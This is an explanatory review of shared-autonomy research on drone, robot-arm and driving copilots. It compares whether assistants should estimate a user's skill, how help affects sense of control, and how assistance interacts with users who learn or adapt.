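Even when a copilot is trained with pilots of varied skill, it is unclear how it should treat an expert. One view is that a single copilot can serve everyone if it corrects only mistakes. Experts make few mistakes, so the copilot rarely changes their commands, and it doesn't need to estimate their skill. The other view is that the copilot must estimate skill and adjust its help, because the same swerve may be a novice's error or an expert's deliberate detour, and because an expert may not want the help that a novice depends on.

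### One copilot for every drone pilot

The best evidence for the first view comes from *Reinforcement Learning for Shared Autonomy Drone Landings* (Backman, Kulić and Chung, 2022). Twenty-eight people landed a real drone on nine platforms, each half a metre square. They stood 11 metres behind the middle platform, where depth is hard to judge. Everyone made ten landings alone and ten with a copilot, and half began with the copilot. The copilot received images of the platforms from cameras on the drone, but no information about which platform the pilot had been assigned. The drone flew at the average of the velocities commanded by the pilot and the copilot.

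Even when pilot and copilot share control equally, the copilot can help a novice more than an expert. Suppose the drone moves at the average of their two commands and should be approaching the platform at 0.2 metres per second. If a novice commands 0.6, the copilot has to command −0.2. If an expert commands 0.25, the copilot commands 0.15. The copilot follows the same rule with both, but the gap between the two commands is 0.8 for the novice and 0.1 for the expert. To encourage small gaps, its training subtracted a penalty proportional to ‖a − m‖, where *a* is the pilot's command and *m* the copilot's, from a reward for landing gently and in the right place.

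The copilot trained only with simulated pilots. Each began with a wrong idea Ĝ of where the platform was and revised it at every step:

Ĝ′ = Ĝ + c(m − a)/K₁ + k(G − Ĝ)/K₂.

Here G is the true position, *k* is the pilot's skill at judging depth, *c* is how readily the pilot goes along with the copilot, and K₁ and K₂ are constants. Pilots also differed in how sharply they moved the stick and how fast they liked to fly. The four pilot traits varied independently from one landing to the next. Even a copilot with no explicit estimate of skill needed to train with pilots of different habits. In simulated landings with pilots who varied in all four traits, a copilot succeeded 96.4% of the time if its training pilots had also varied in all four, and 81.6% of the time if they had varied only in *c* and *k*.

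In the study with real pilots, the success rate rose from 51.4% alone to 98.2% with the copilot. Individual rates ranged from 10% to 80% alone, but nobody fell below 90% with the copilot. Five of the 280 assisted landings failed, so five people must have failed once each and the other 23 never failed.

The copilot's network had a memory, so it may have estimated the pilot's skill without being designed to. But in simulation, removing the memory cell raised the average landing error only from 5.3 to 6.2 centimetres, while unaided simulated pilots averaged 36.2. Most of the benefit therefore did not depend on a long record of how the pilot flew.

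### What the regressions can show

Backman and colleagues also checked whether experience still mattered once people had help. They used regression to find the weighted sum of survey answers that best predicted each person's landing error without help. Experience with drones and joysticks predicted smaller errors, and frequent video gaming predicted larger ones. They turned the predicted error into a proficiency score from 0 to 1, then fitted straight lines relating that score to landing error, success, time and distance flown. All four slopes were statistically significant when people flew without help, but none was when they had help.

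Unaided landing error varies with the score partly because the researchers chose the score to predict it. The flat slopes with help don't result from that choice, but they are weaker evidence than they seem. With 28 people, a correlation has to exceed about 0.37 to be significant at the 5% level, and if the true correlation were 0.3, a study of this size would find a significant one only about one time in three. The study rules out the possibility that novices using the copilot do far worse than experts, but modest differences could remain.

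The study also had no participants who needed almost no help, since even the best unaided pilot missed one landing in five. Assistance has more room to worsen the performance of someone that skilled. In Sha and colleagues' simulated peg task, the copilot kept correcting an expert and made her perform worse.

*From Novice to Skilled* (Backman, Kulić and Chung, 2023), a follow-up with 29 people, did find differences between pilots. Participants had to rotate the drone as well as move it, and photograph some platforms before landing on another. Landing success was about 96% with help and 17% without, though only ten people came back to fly without help. Proficiency, calculated with the earlier formula, again did not significantly predict success or accuracy with help, but it did predict speed and distance. From the bottom of the proficiency scale to the top, the fitted landing time fell by 9.7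 seconds per metre of starting distance, compared with an average of around 14 seconds per metre.

With help, novices succeeded about as often as experts but still flew less efficiently. Backman and colleagues attribute this mainly to the approach, where novices lost track of which way the drone was facing before the copilot could infer their destination. A pilot who flies the wrong way by mistake looks much like one who wants a different platform, so a copilot that corrects only errors can't yet tell whether there is one to correct. This part of the result favours estimating the pilot's skill, if a few actions are enough to reveal it.

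Better pilots also received less help, and Backman and colleagues suggest that the copilot was adjusting to their ability. But they measured help as the gap between the pilot's command and the copilot's, and that gap is smaller for experts even when the copilot does not adjust to skill, as in the example with 0.8 and 0.1. The finding therefore fits the first view at least as well as the second.

Proficiency did not significantly predict which form of help people preferred. All three forms used the same copilot, either by itself, with red and green lights that signalled when to go ahead, or with a headset that displayed the drone's position and heading. Flying alone was not an option, so the rankings can't show whether experts wanted less help. The most proficient pilots were estimated to rank the lights 0.69 places lower than the least proficient pilots would, which is not a tiny difference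 when there are only three places. With 29 people and the study's 1% threshold, a correlation must reach nearly 0.5 to count as significant.

### Helping only where a pilot is weak

A drone pilot may hover well but brake badly, and a single skill score would not show this. *Multidimensional Skill Training for Human Users via Shared Control* (Lin, Byeon and Hwang, 2026) divides drone flying into five sub-skills. One network uses the last three seconds of flight to recognise which sub-skill the pilot is using, and another scores how expert-like the flying is, from 0 to 1. The pilot gets 10% of the control for a score of up to 0.3, half for a score of up to 0.7, and all of it for a higher score. An autopilot has the rest. Lin and colleagues use three fixed levels because earlier research found that a continuously changing share can confuse people.

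They tested this on simulated pilots, which they made by adding noise and delay to correct commands, in different amounts for each sub-skill. The table shows the average error in following a set course and the autopilot's average share of control.

| Sub-skill | Error, no help | Error, one overall score | Error, separate scores | Autopilot's share, one score | Autopilot's share, separate scores |
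|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hovering | 1.72 | 1.53 | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Turning | 1.84 | 1.01 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Moving without turning | 1.70 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Climbing or descending | 3.11 | 3.12 | 1.92 | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| Slowing to a stop | 2.59 | 1.47 | 1.12 | 0.31 | 0.49 |

Separate scores gave the lowest error every time, which favours the second view. But in four of the five rows they also gave more control to the autopilot, which knew the course, so the extra help would have reduced the error however the system decided to give it. Help was equal only in hovering, where results varied so much between runs (standard deviations of 2.37 and 1.46) that the difference could easily be chance. A copilot with a fixed share of about 0.6 and no skill score would have been a useful comparison.

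The scoring also failed on the easiest course. Experts and novices flew so similarly there that the network scored everyone at about 0.5, and the autopilot kept roughly half the control even with the best pilots. A copilot that estimates skill poorly can therefore leave an expert with less control than she might have had with a copilot that doesn't estimate skill.

Lin and colleagues want to train pilots as well as help them, so their system withdraws help as scores improve. *Shared Autonomy for Proximal Teaching* (2025) has a related aim and uses shared control to estimate which sub-skills a learner would gain most from practising.

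### When operators step in

Skill affects when people act as well as how. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026), 27 people supervised a simulated robot as it explored four tunnels. Each person could step in once per tunnel by marking a place for the robot to go. Everybody watched the same recording until they stepped in, and the researchers later simulated what the robot would have done next.

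The 11 novices stepped in significantly earlier than the 11 intermediate and five experienced operators, who gave the robot more time to free itself. After an intermediate or experienced operator stepped in, the robot explored more of the tunnel than it did alone, but the gain after a novice stepped in was not significant. In one of the four tunnels, the robot did best with no human help.

This favours the second view, since it suggests that a robot should weigh an instruction according to who gives it. But the evidence is thin. Only five operators were experienced, and the analysis appears to treat each person's four interventions as independent, which would make the differences look more certain than they are. Supervising a robot that drives itself is also a different job from steering one.

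Asking people how confident they are would be a poor way to estimate their skill. Among the 19 participants who answered, novices rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10 on average, intermediate operators at 4.2 and experienced ones at 6.8. Most participants wanted the robot to ask when it needed help, and expertise had no significant effect on that preference.

### When success, effort and control disagree

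Help can raise success and reduce effort while weakening a person's sense of control. Tests of *SAPS*, which blends joystick commands with a pretrained robot policy, measured success, effort and preference, but not sense of control. The policy controls the robot whenever the user lets go of the joystick, so the amount of human input depends on the user rather than an estimate of skill. The table gives the range across three ways of blending.

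| Users and setting | Success, policy alone | Success, joystick alone | Success, blended | Share of time with human input, blended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 people, simulation | 8.3% | 44.0% | 44.0–75.0% | 32–47% |
| 13 people, real robot | 8.3% | 34.5% | 64.3–77.4% | 43–45% |
| Expert user, simulation | 15.0% | 98.8% | 92.6–97.4% | 11–30% |

The rows are only roughly comparable, because the expert worked on ten tasks and the wider group on two in each setting, but they fit the first view. The wider group's gains were mostly in success rate. The expert already succeeded almost every time, but finished in 11 to 13 seconds instead of 46 and steered for a small part of the time. One result with a real robot points the other way, since expert joystick control closed a drawer every time and an equal blend did so 80% of the time.

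Preference did not follow from these figures. On the real robot, none of the 13 people ranked the plain joystick first, but a man with quadriplegia who was very experienced at controlling robots ranked it first both in simulation and on the real robot. In simulation, blending raised his success and cut his time by 17%, and two of the three blends lowered his reported workload from 39 out of 100 to 25 and 28. On the real robot, he was again faster with blending and equally successful, but he reported more workload with every blend. He is only one person and had no training with the system, but his case shows that someone can do better with less effort and still prefer the plain joystick.

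Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025) measured the loss of control directly in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*. Twenty-four people steered a robot arm toward an object while the researchers varied the robot's share of control from 0 to 1. As the share rose, the arm took shorter paths and people felt less in control. The correlation between path length and sense of control was 0.52. The robot always had the right goal, so wrong guesses about the goal can't explain the loss. People tended to feel less in control when the arm's motion departed further from their command.

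By that measure, a copilot that corrects only mistakes should bother novices most, because it changes their commands most. But experts may notice changes more readily. According to one theory, people's sense of control comes from comparing what happens with what they expected, and someone who is unsure what a command will do has only a vague expectation to compare with the result. None of these studies tested that explanation.

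People can accept help even when it makes them feel less free. In the first drone study, about half the participants agreed that flying alone gave them more freedom, but 85% preferred landing with the copilot. Some disliked the way it completed the landing by itself. From their drone studies, Backman and colleagues conclude that people want to make decisions such as when to land, and are happy to leave fine alignment to the machine. A copilot could divide the work this way for pilots of any skill.

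Letting people set the amount of help themselves would also avoid the need to estimate skill. Collier and colleagues gave participants a dial for this that started at 0.5. Participants did not move the dial during the task in two-thirds of attempts, and its average setting was close to 0.5 in just over half. Many people may therefore accept the default.

The clearest case for giving novices and experts different help comes from *AssistDLO* (Güler, Manschitz and colleagues, 2026), in which 22 people used a two-armed robot to untangle knots. One form of help guided the grippers onto the rope, and another displayed the rope's estimated shape. Guidance raised success among inexperienced users from 71% to 88%, but experts preferred the display, so a copilot that only guides the grippers could not satisfy them by guiding less. Guidance worked well with stiff ropes, while the display was more useful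 with long, floppy ones. In *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (2026), participants also split into a group that favoured no help and a group that favoured help built around safety. Opinions of the options in between were mixed, so a copilot designed for the average user could please neither group.

### A direct test

None of these studies tested people of different skill levels on the same task with two copilots that differed only in whether they estimated skill. A direct test would do that, with both copilots trained on the same simulated pilots. It would include experts who rarely fail alone, because unneeded corrections could harm them, and it would require the copilot to infer the goal.

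A third copilot should receive the skill score of another pilot picked at random. It would give about as much help overall as the copilot with the correct scores, so any advantage of the correct scores would have to come from matching the help to the person. This comparison would remove the ambiguity in Lin and colleagues' results.

The researchers would need to record success, effort and sense of control separately, and let people rank flying alone among the options. They would also need more participants. If the skill estimate helps novices more than experts by half a standard deviation of the gain, a study would need about 64 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The sessions should also be short, since pilots may gain or lose skill while the copilot helps them.

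## Whether people act the same once they are helped

A copilot trained with a fixed human policy, or with a distribution of them, learns to help people who act the same with help as without it. Real users may change how they act, a limitation Sha and colleagues acknowledge in their own simulated pilot. While being helped, users may discover what they want, adopt the copilot's way of doing the task, or gain or lose skill.

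The method can still work when people act differently once they are helped. Suppose a pilot steers a little less carefully each time the arm corrects her. Her steering still follows a fixed rule, which a policy with memory can express, so a designer who knew the rule could train a copilot against it as before. Learning the rule is difficult because recordings of people steering alone don't show how they react to corrections. Results from Laidlaw and colleagues' building game hint that this matters, since their clone of people working with an assistant was a better training partner than their clone of people working alone.

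### People who are still finding out what they want

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies how a robot could help someone who can't know which option is best before trying them, such as a guest in a house with four unfamiliar teas. In a multi-armed bandit problem, a player repeatedly chooses among options whose average rewards are unknown. In the assistive version, the person asks for an option, and the robot provides that option or another. The person then experiences the reward, but the robot never observes it and must learn from the requests alone. Regret is the reward the pair loses compared with taking the best option every time.

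If the person already knows their favourite and only sometimes asks for something else by mistake, the robot can serve whatever they have requested most often. Chan and colleagues proved that the expected regret then stays below a fixed limit, however long the pair continues. With two teas, the limit is

Δ / (√f₁ − √f₂)²,

where Δ is how much worse the second tea is, and f₁ and f₂ are how often the person asks for each. Someone who asks for their favourite 80% of the time gives a limit of 5Δ, so the robot will serve the wrong tea no more than five times on average.

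No robot can guarantee bounded regret when the person it helps is still learning. Even for a player who sees every reward, regret in general grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds, and the robot has less information than that player.

The same robot can also lock a learner into a mistake. Suppose a familiar tea is always worth 0.5, while a new one is worth 1 on eight days in ten and 0 on the other two. A person who always asks for the tea with the best average so far tries the new one. There is a 20% chance that this cup is bad, in which case they go back to the familiar tea. A robot that serves the most frequent request, or the latest one if there is a tie, will then serve the familiar tea from then on, which is worth 0.3 a day less on average than the new one.

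A robot that models the person as learning would bring the new tea again at longer and longer intervals, and otherwise serve whatever the person has requested most often. Chan and colleagues proved that the share of wrong choices then falls to zero in the long run, as long as the person asks most often for the option with the best average so far. Helping a learner well can therefore mean overriding a clear request, which a copilot that makes the smallest possible corrections is designed to avoid.

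A person who learns well alone isn't always easier to help. Someone following the "win-stay, lose-shift" rule repeats the last choice if it turned out well and otherwise switches at random. They never settle on the best option, but each request they make reveals whether the last reward was good. A robot that knows the rule can therefore work out every reward and choose as well as the best possible player. In simulations of 50 rounds, the pair's regret was 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best learner without help.

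Chan and colleagues trained assistants for five kinds of learner and for a person who already knows what they want, then tested every assistant with every kind of person. There were four options, each paying 1 point with its own unknown probability, and the best would earn about 40 points in 50 rounds. The greedy learner usually takes the option with the best average so far. Thompson sampling chooses each option with the probability that it is the best. The upper-credible-limit rule favours options that might still turn out well, and the Gittins index is a near-optimal way to plan. The table shows how many points each assistant added compared with no help.

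| Actual person | Trained for greedy | For win-stay, lose-shift | For Thompson | For upper limit | For Gittins | For a person who knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 2.13 | −0.60 | −2.18 | −2.20 | −0.11 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 0.94 | 3.75 | 0.80 | 0.10 | −2.21 | −1.97 |
| Thompson | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.44 | −1.53 | −0.19 |
| Upper limit | 1.76 | −1.19 | 2.51 | 2.43 | 0.74 | 1.28 |
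| Gittins | −1.09 | −0.28 | −0.77 | −0.85 | −0.71 | −1.50 |
| Already knows | 0.24 | 1.17 | 1.24 | 1.28 | −3.09 | 1.46 |

The assistant trained for a person who already knows what they want left four of the five learners worse off than no help. Assuming the wrong kind of learning was usually less harmful than assuming none, but in 11 of the 20 pairings of an assistant with a learner it wasn't trained for, the result was still worse than no help. The assistant trained for the greedy learner helped the widest range of learners, all except the Gittins planner.

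Some of these losses probably come from imperfect training. The Gittins planner lost 0.71 points even with the assistant trained for it, although that assistant could have avoided any loss by granting every request. All the learners are also programs, which Chan and colleagues list as a major limitation. The upper-credible-limit rule is probably the most like people, since other researchers have used it to model human choices. Four of the five mismatched assistants still helped it. The danger to real people may therefore be smaller than the whole table suggests.

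### People who come round to the robot's plan

The hindsight optimization of Javdani and colleagues assumes that users have chosen the right goal and will keep it. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues, 2017) lets the user's goal change in response to the robot. In its task, a person steers a robot arm toward one of two bottles, but the robot has information that the other is better to pick up first, perhaps because the one the person chose is too heavy.

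Their model describes each person by an adaptability *p*. When the robot appears to head for a different goal, the person switches to it with probability *p* and otherwise keeps their own. The robot cannot observe *p* or the goal, so it keeps a joint belief over both. Suppose it starts out treating adaptabilities of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 as equally likely, and the person's pushes make their goal obvious. It first predicts a 0.5 chance that they will switch. If the robot heads for the other bottle and the person insists on theirs, the predicted chance falls to 0.25, and to 0.17 if they insist again.

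The reward must also make the robot yield to the person, because in shared autonomy only the robot's own motions move the arm. If the reward depended only on the task, the robot would ignore the joystick and always take the better bottle. Nikolaidis and colleagues therefore gave a reward of 11 for the better bottle and 10 for the other, and subtracted 0.32 for each step in which the robot seemed to pursue a different goal from the person's. The extra point for the better bottle offsets about three steps of disagreement, so the robot tries to lead at first but yields if the person persists.

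Fifty-one people each cleared the table three times with one of three robots. Everyone first said which bottle they wanted, and the researchers then made the other one the better choice. Of the 16 people with the adaptive robot, 12 went to the better bottle at least once and nine did so on their last attempt. Of the 17 with a robot that always followed their preference, only two ever switched. A human policy learned from those 17 people would have predicted almost no switching and been badly wrong about similar people with the adaptive robot.

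People trusted the adaptive robot significantly more than one that always went to the better bottle. The comparison is not quite fair, because the researchers warned users of the adaptive and obedient robots that the robot "has a mind of its own" but did not report warning the others. Trust did not differ significantly between the adaptive and obedient robots, but with groups of 16 and 17 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. The overview *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) reports the same pattern for carrying objects together and for moving around people.

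The bottles stood symmetrically on the table, and the second was better only because the researchers had defined it that way. Participants gave up a preference that probably meant little to them. Someone who wants the left cup because it holds her tea has more to lose by switching, and a robot that counts her switch as a success would not detect the loss. The method is safest where the robot has real information that the person lacks, such as which grasp will slip.

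### When both sides learn

People may also adapt in more complex ways than switching with a fixed probability. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues asked how well a person and an assistant could do if both learned from repeated play. In each of *T* rounds, the person sees the current preference θₜ and acts. The assistant sees the action but not the preference, and responds. Both then receive a reward between 0 and 1.

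Assistance regret compares their total with that of the best fixed pair of policies, chosen with hindsight:

(1 − 1/e) · max Σₜ r(π, σ; θₜ) − Σₜ r(πₜ, σₜ; θₜ),

where the maximum is over all pairs of a human policy π and an assistant policy σ. The factor 1 − 1/e is the 63% limit on what efficient algorithms can guarantee. If the regret grows more slowly than *T*, the pair's average reward eventually reaches at least that share.

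Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give one pair of algorithms whose regret over T rounds grows as T^(3/4) and another whose regret grows as √T, apart from logarithmic factors. No algorithm can improve on √T by more than logarithmic factors. Cutting the average regret per round to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many rounds at the T^(3/4) rate, compared with 100 times as many at the √T rate. The T^(3/4) bound also contains the factor M_H^(5/4) · M_A^(3/4), where M_H and M_A are the numbers of actions open to the person and the assistant. With five joystick moves and two copilot motions, this bound guarantees nothing for the first 25,000 rounds, even if the unstated constant is 1 and the logarithms are ignored.

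The guarantees depend on two conditions. The assistant must observe the reward after each round, unlike the robot in the bandit problem, so a pilot might have to report how well every attempt went. The preferences may change from round to round, but not in response to what the pair has done. If an adversary can choose them in response, then in some games the pair falls short of the best fixed policies by a constant amount per round. The guarantees also don't cover a person who comes to prefer the bottle the robot chose, even though she isn't an adversary.

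They also require the person to run an algorithm that plans for both players, act out her half of the plan, and change the plan only about √T times in *T* rounds. The assistant can use any learning method that catches up quickly after each change. For the faster rate, the two must agree on a code beforehand. Whenever the plan changes, the person stops steering toward her goal, enters a random sequence as a signal, and then spells out the assistant's new policy. With five joystick moves, two copilot motions and 10,000 rounds, the signal takes 12 pushes and the policy takes three.

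Nobody steers a robot arm like this, so the theorems describe what two cooperating programs could achieve rather than what people will do. Designers can still use the part of the proof that splits the regret into regret from the person's own plan and regret from the assistant catching up each time the plan changes. It implies that an assistant can cope with a person who changes, as long as the changes are far apart compared with the time it needs to learn. The assistant could keep up with a habit that shifts every few months, but not with a pilot who responds to every correction.

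### Practising with a copilot

Skill usually changes over many sessions, and a copilot can speed up or slow down that change. *Shared Autonomy for Proximal Teaching* uses the "zone of proximal development" from educational psychology, which is what a student can do with help but not yet alone. Its method, Z-COACH, compares how someone drives with and without help on each sub-skill of motor racing, and coaches the sub-skill with the largest gap.

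Fifty people with no racing experience drove a simulated two-mile track. After laps alone and laps in which a program had 80% of the control, 30 of them practised for five minutes, either alone or with coaching. The coached drivers had full control of the steering, throttle or brake, whichever they most needed to practise, while the program kept 80% of the control over the other two. Everyone then drove three laps alone.

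Coached drivers cut their lap time by 29 seconds on average, compared with 11 for those who practised alone. They also crossed lane lines or left the track 33.5 fewer times, compared with 3.4 fewer for the others, and drove more smoothly. These differences were statistically significant. However, the coached drivers also received advice on which skill to practise, which may explain part of their gain. No group received coaching on a skill picked at random, so the study can't show how much picking the right skill matters.

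Drivers found the coaching more challenging than the earlier 80% help but about as helpful. One driver didn't feel "better when doing it" but noticed an improvement in the laps afterwards. If people are asked during practice whether a copilot is helping, their answers could therefore favour the copilot that teaches them least.

A later study by several of the same researchers compared unaided skill after different kinds of help. Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal State Nudging*, built a copilot that guides people toward situations from which they can learn. It scores each state *s* by

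φ(s) = (expected reward from *s* with help) − (expected reward from *s* alone),

rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. It then looks for a route with a high sum of average φ and task reward, each with a weight of one half. The design also reduces the copilot's share of control from α to α(1 − φ) in states with a high score. With α at 0.8 and φ at 0.75, the share falls to 0.2, so the student does most of the driving where there is most to learn.

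The score is meant to be low for states that are too easy or too hard, since help would make little difference there. But a program with 80% of the control can take a corner that is far beyond the student, so the gap will be large there too. A high score may therefore mark a corner where the program drives well rather than one where the student is ready to learn. Srivastava and colleagues also calculated the scores for the driving tasks from recordings of other novices and kept them fixed, so two students in the same position at the same speed received the same nudge.

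In the driving simulator CARLA, 30 people raced on the same track and 30 parked between two cars. Each person drove alone, practised, then drove alone again. One group practised with nudging, one with an ordinary blend that gave the program 80% of the control, and one without help.

In racing, nudged drivers improved their unaided lap time about five times as much as drivers who had practised with the blend. Both groups had fewer than half as many collisions during practice as people who practised alone. But the drivers had been told to finish the lap as quickly as possible, and practising alone improved lap time significantly more than nudging did. Nudging was significantly better for smoothness and for staying close to an expert's route, and Srivastava and colleagues suggest that people practising alone fixated on their time.

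In parking, nudging had its clearest advantage when the car started at an angle nobody had practised. The gain from nudging was then more than seven times the gain from the blend. During practice, nudged drivers had significantly fewer collisions than drivers without help, but drivers using the blend had the fewest.

Each method had only about ten people per task, and a ratio of five or seven doesn't show how large either gain was. The experiments lasted an hour and the drivers were learning a new task, so the results are good evidence that heavy help can hold back learning, but not that it erodes a skill people already have. Showing that would take experienced drivers and a test weeks or months later. For simulated students in Lunar Lander, where the researchers could try more settings, giving the copilot more than a tenth of the control didn't improve assisted landings and made the students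 worse at landing alone.

*Cyber Racing Coach* (2025) accounts for the change in skill more directly, by reducing steering assistance as the driver's performance improves. Training with a fixed pilot gives a copilot no incentive to do this, because the pilot never improves.

### Today's task and the wish to improve

The usual training objective rewards a copilot for success while it is helping. If a pilot would do slightly better today with heavy help, training favours heavy help, because what she fails to learn doesn't reduce the reward before the episode ends.

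Suppose a pilot will practise 20 landings. With heavy help she succeeds in 95% of them but learns little, and later lands successfully alone half the time. With light help she succeeds in 80% of them, and later lands successfully alone 90% of the time. Heavy help gives her three more successful landings during practice, but light help gives her an average of 0.4 more for each landing she later attempts alone. Light help is therefore the better choice if she will attempt at least eight landings alone.

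*AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the conflict between learner and coach as a game in which the learner is rewarded for how well the task goes with help, and the coach for how well the learner could do alone. In an assistance game, both players share one reward. The model explains why a learner may rely on a coach more than is good for her progress, and why the coach should sometimes step back and let her fail.

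It also assumes that the user's progress is what matters. A trainee drone pilot would probably agree, but someone who uses a robot arm to drink tea may not want to get better with a joystick, and a copilot that let her spill the tea for practice would be pursuing a goal that isn't hers. θ should therefore include whether she wants to improve, as well as which cup she wants. An assistance game can represent this by adding her later unaided performance to the shared reward, with a weight that differs between people.

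The copilot will struggle to infer from a pilot's steering how much she values practice relative to finishing the task. Two pilots with the same target and skill may push the joystick in the same way, although one wants to practise and the other only wants to finish. The copilot could ask before the first reach, and it would need to ask again from time to time, because someone who wanted to practise last month may now only want to finish.
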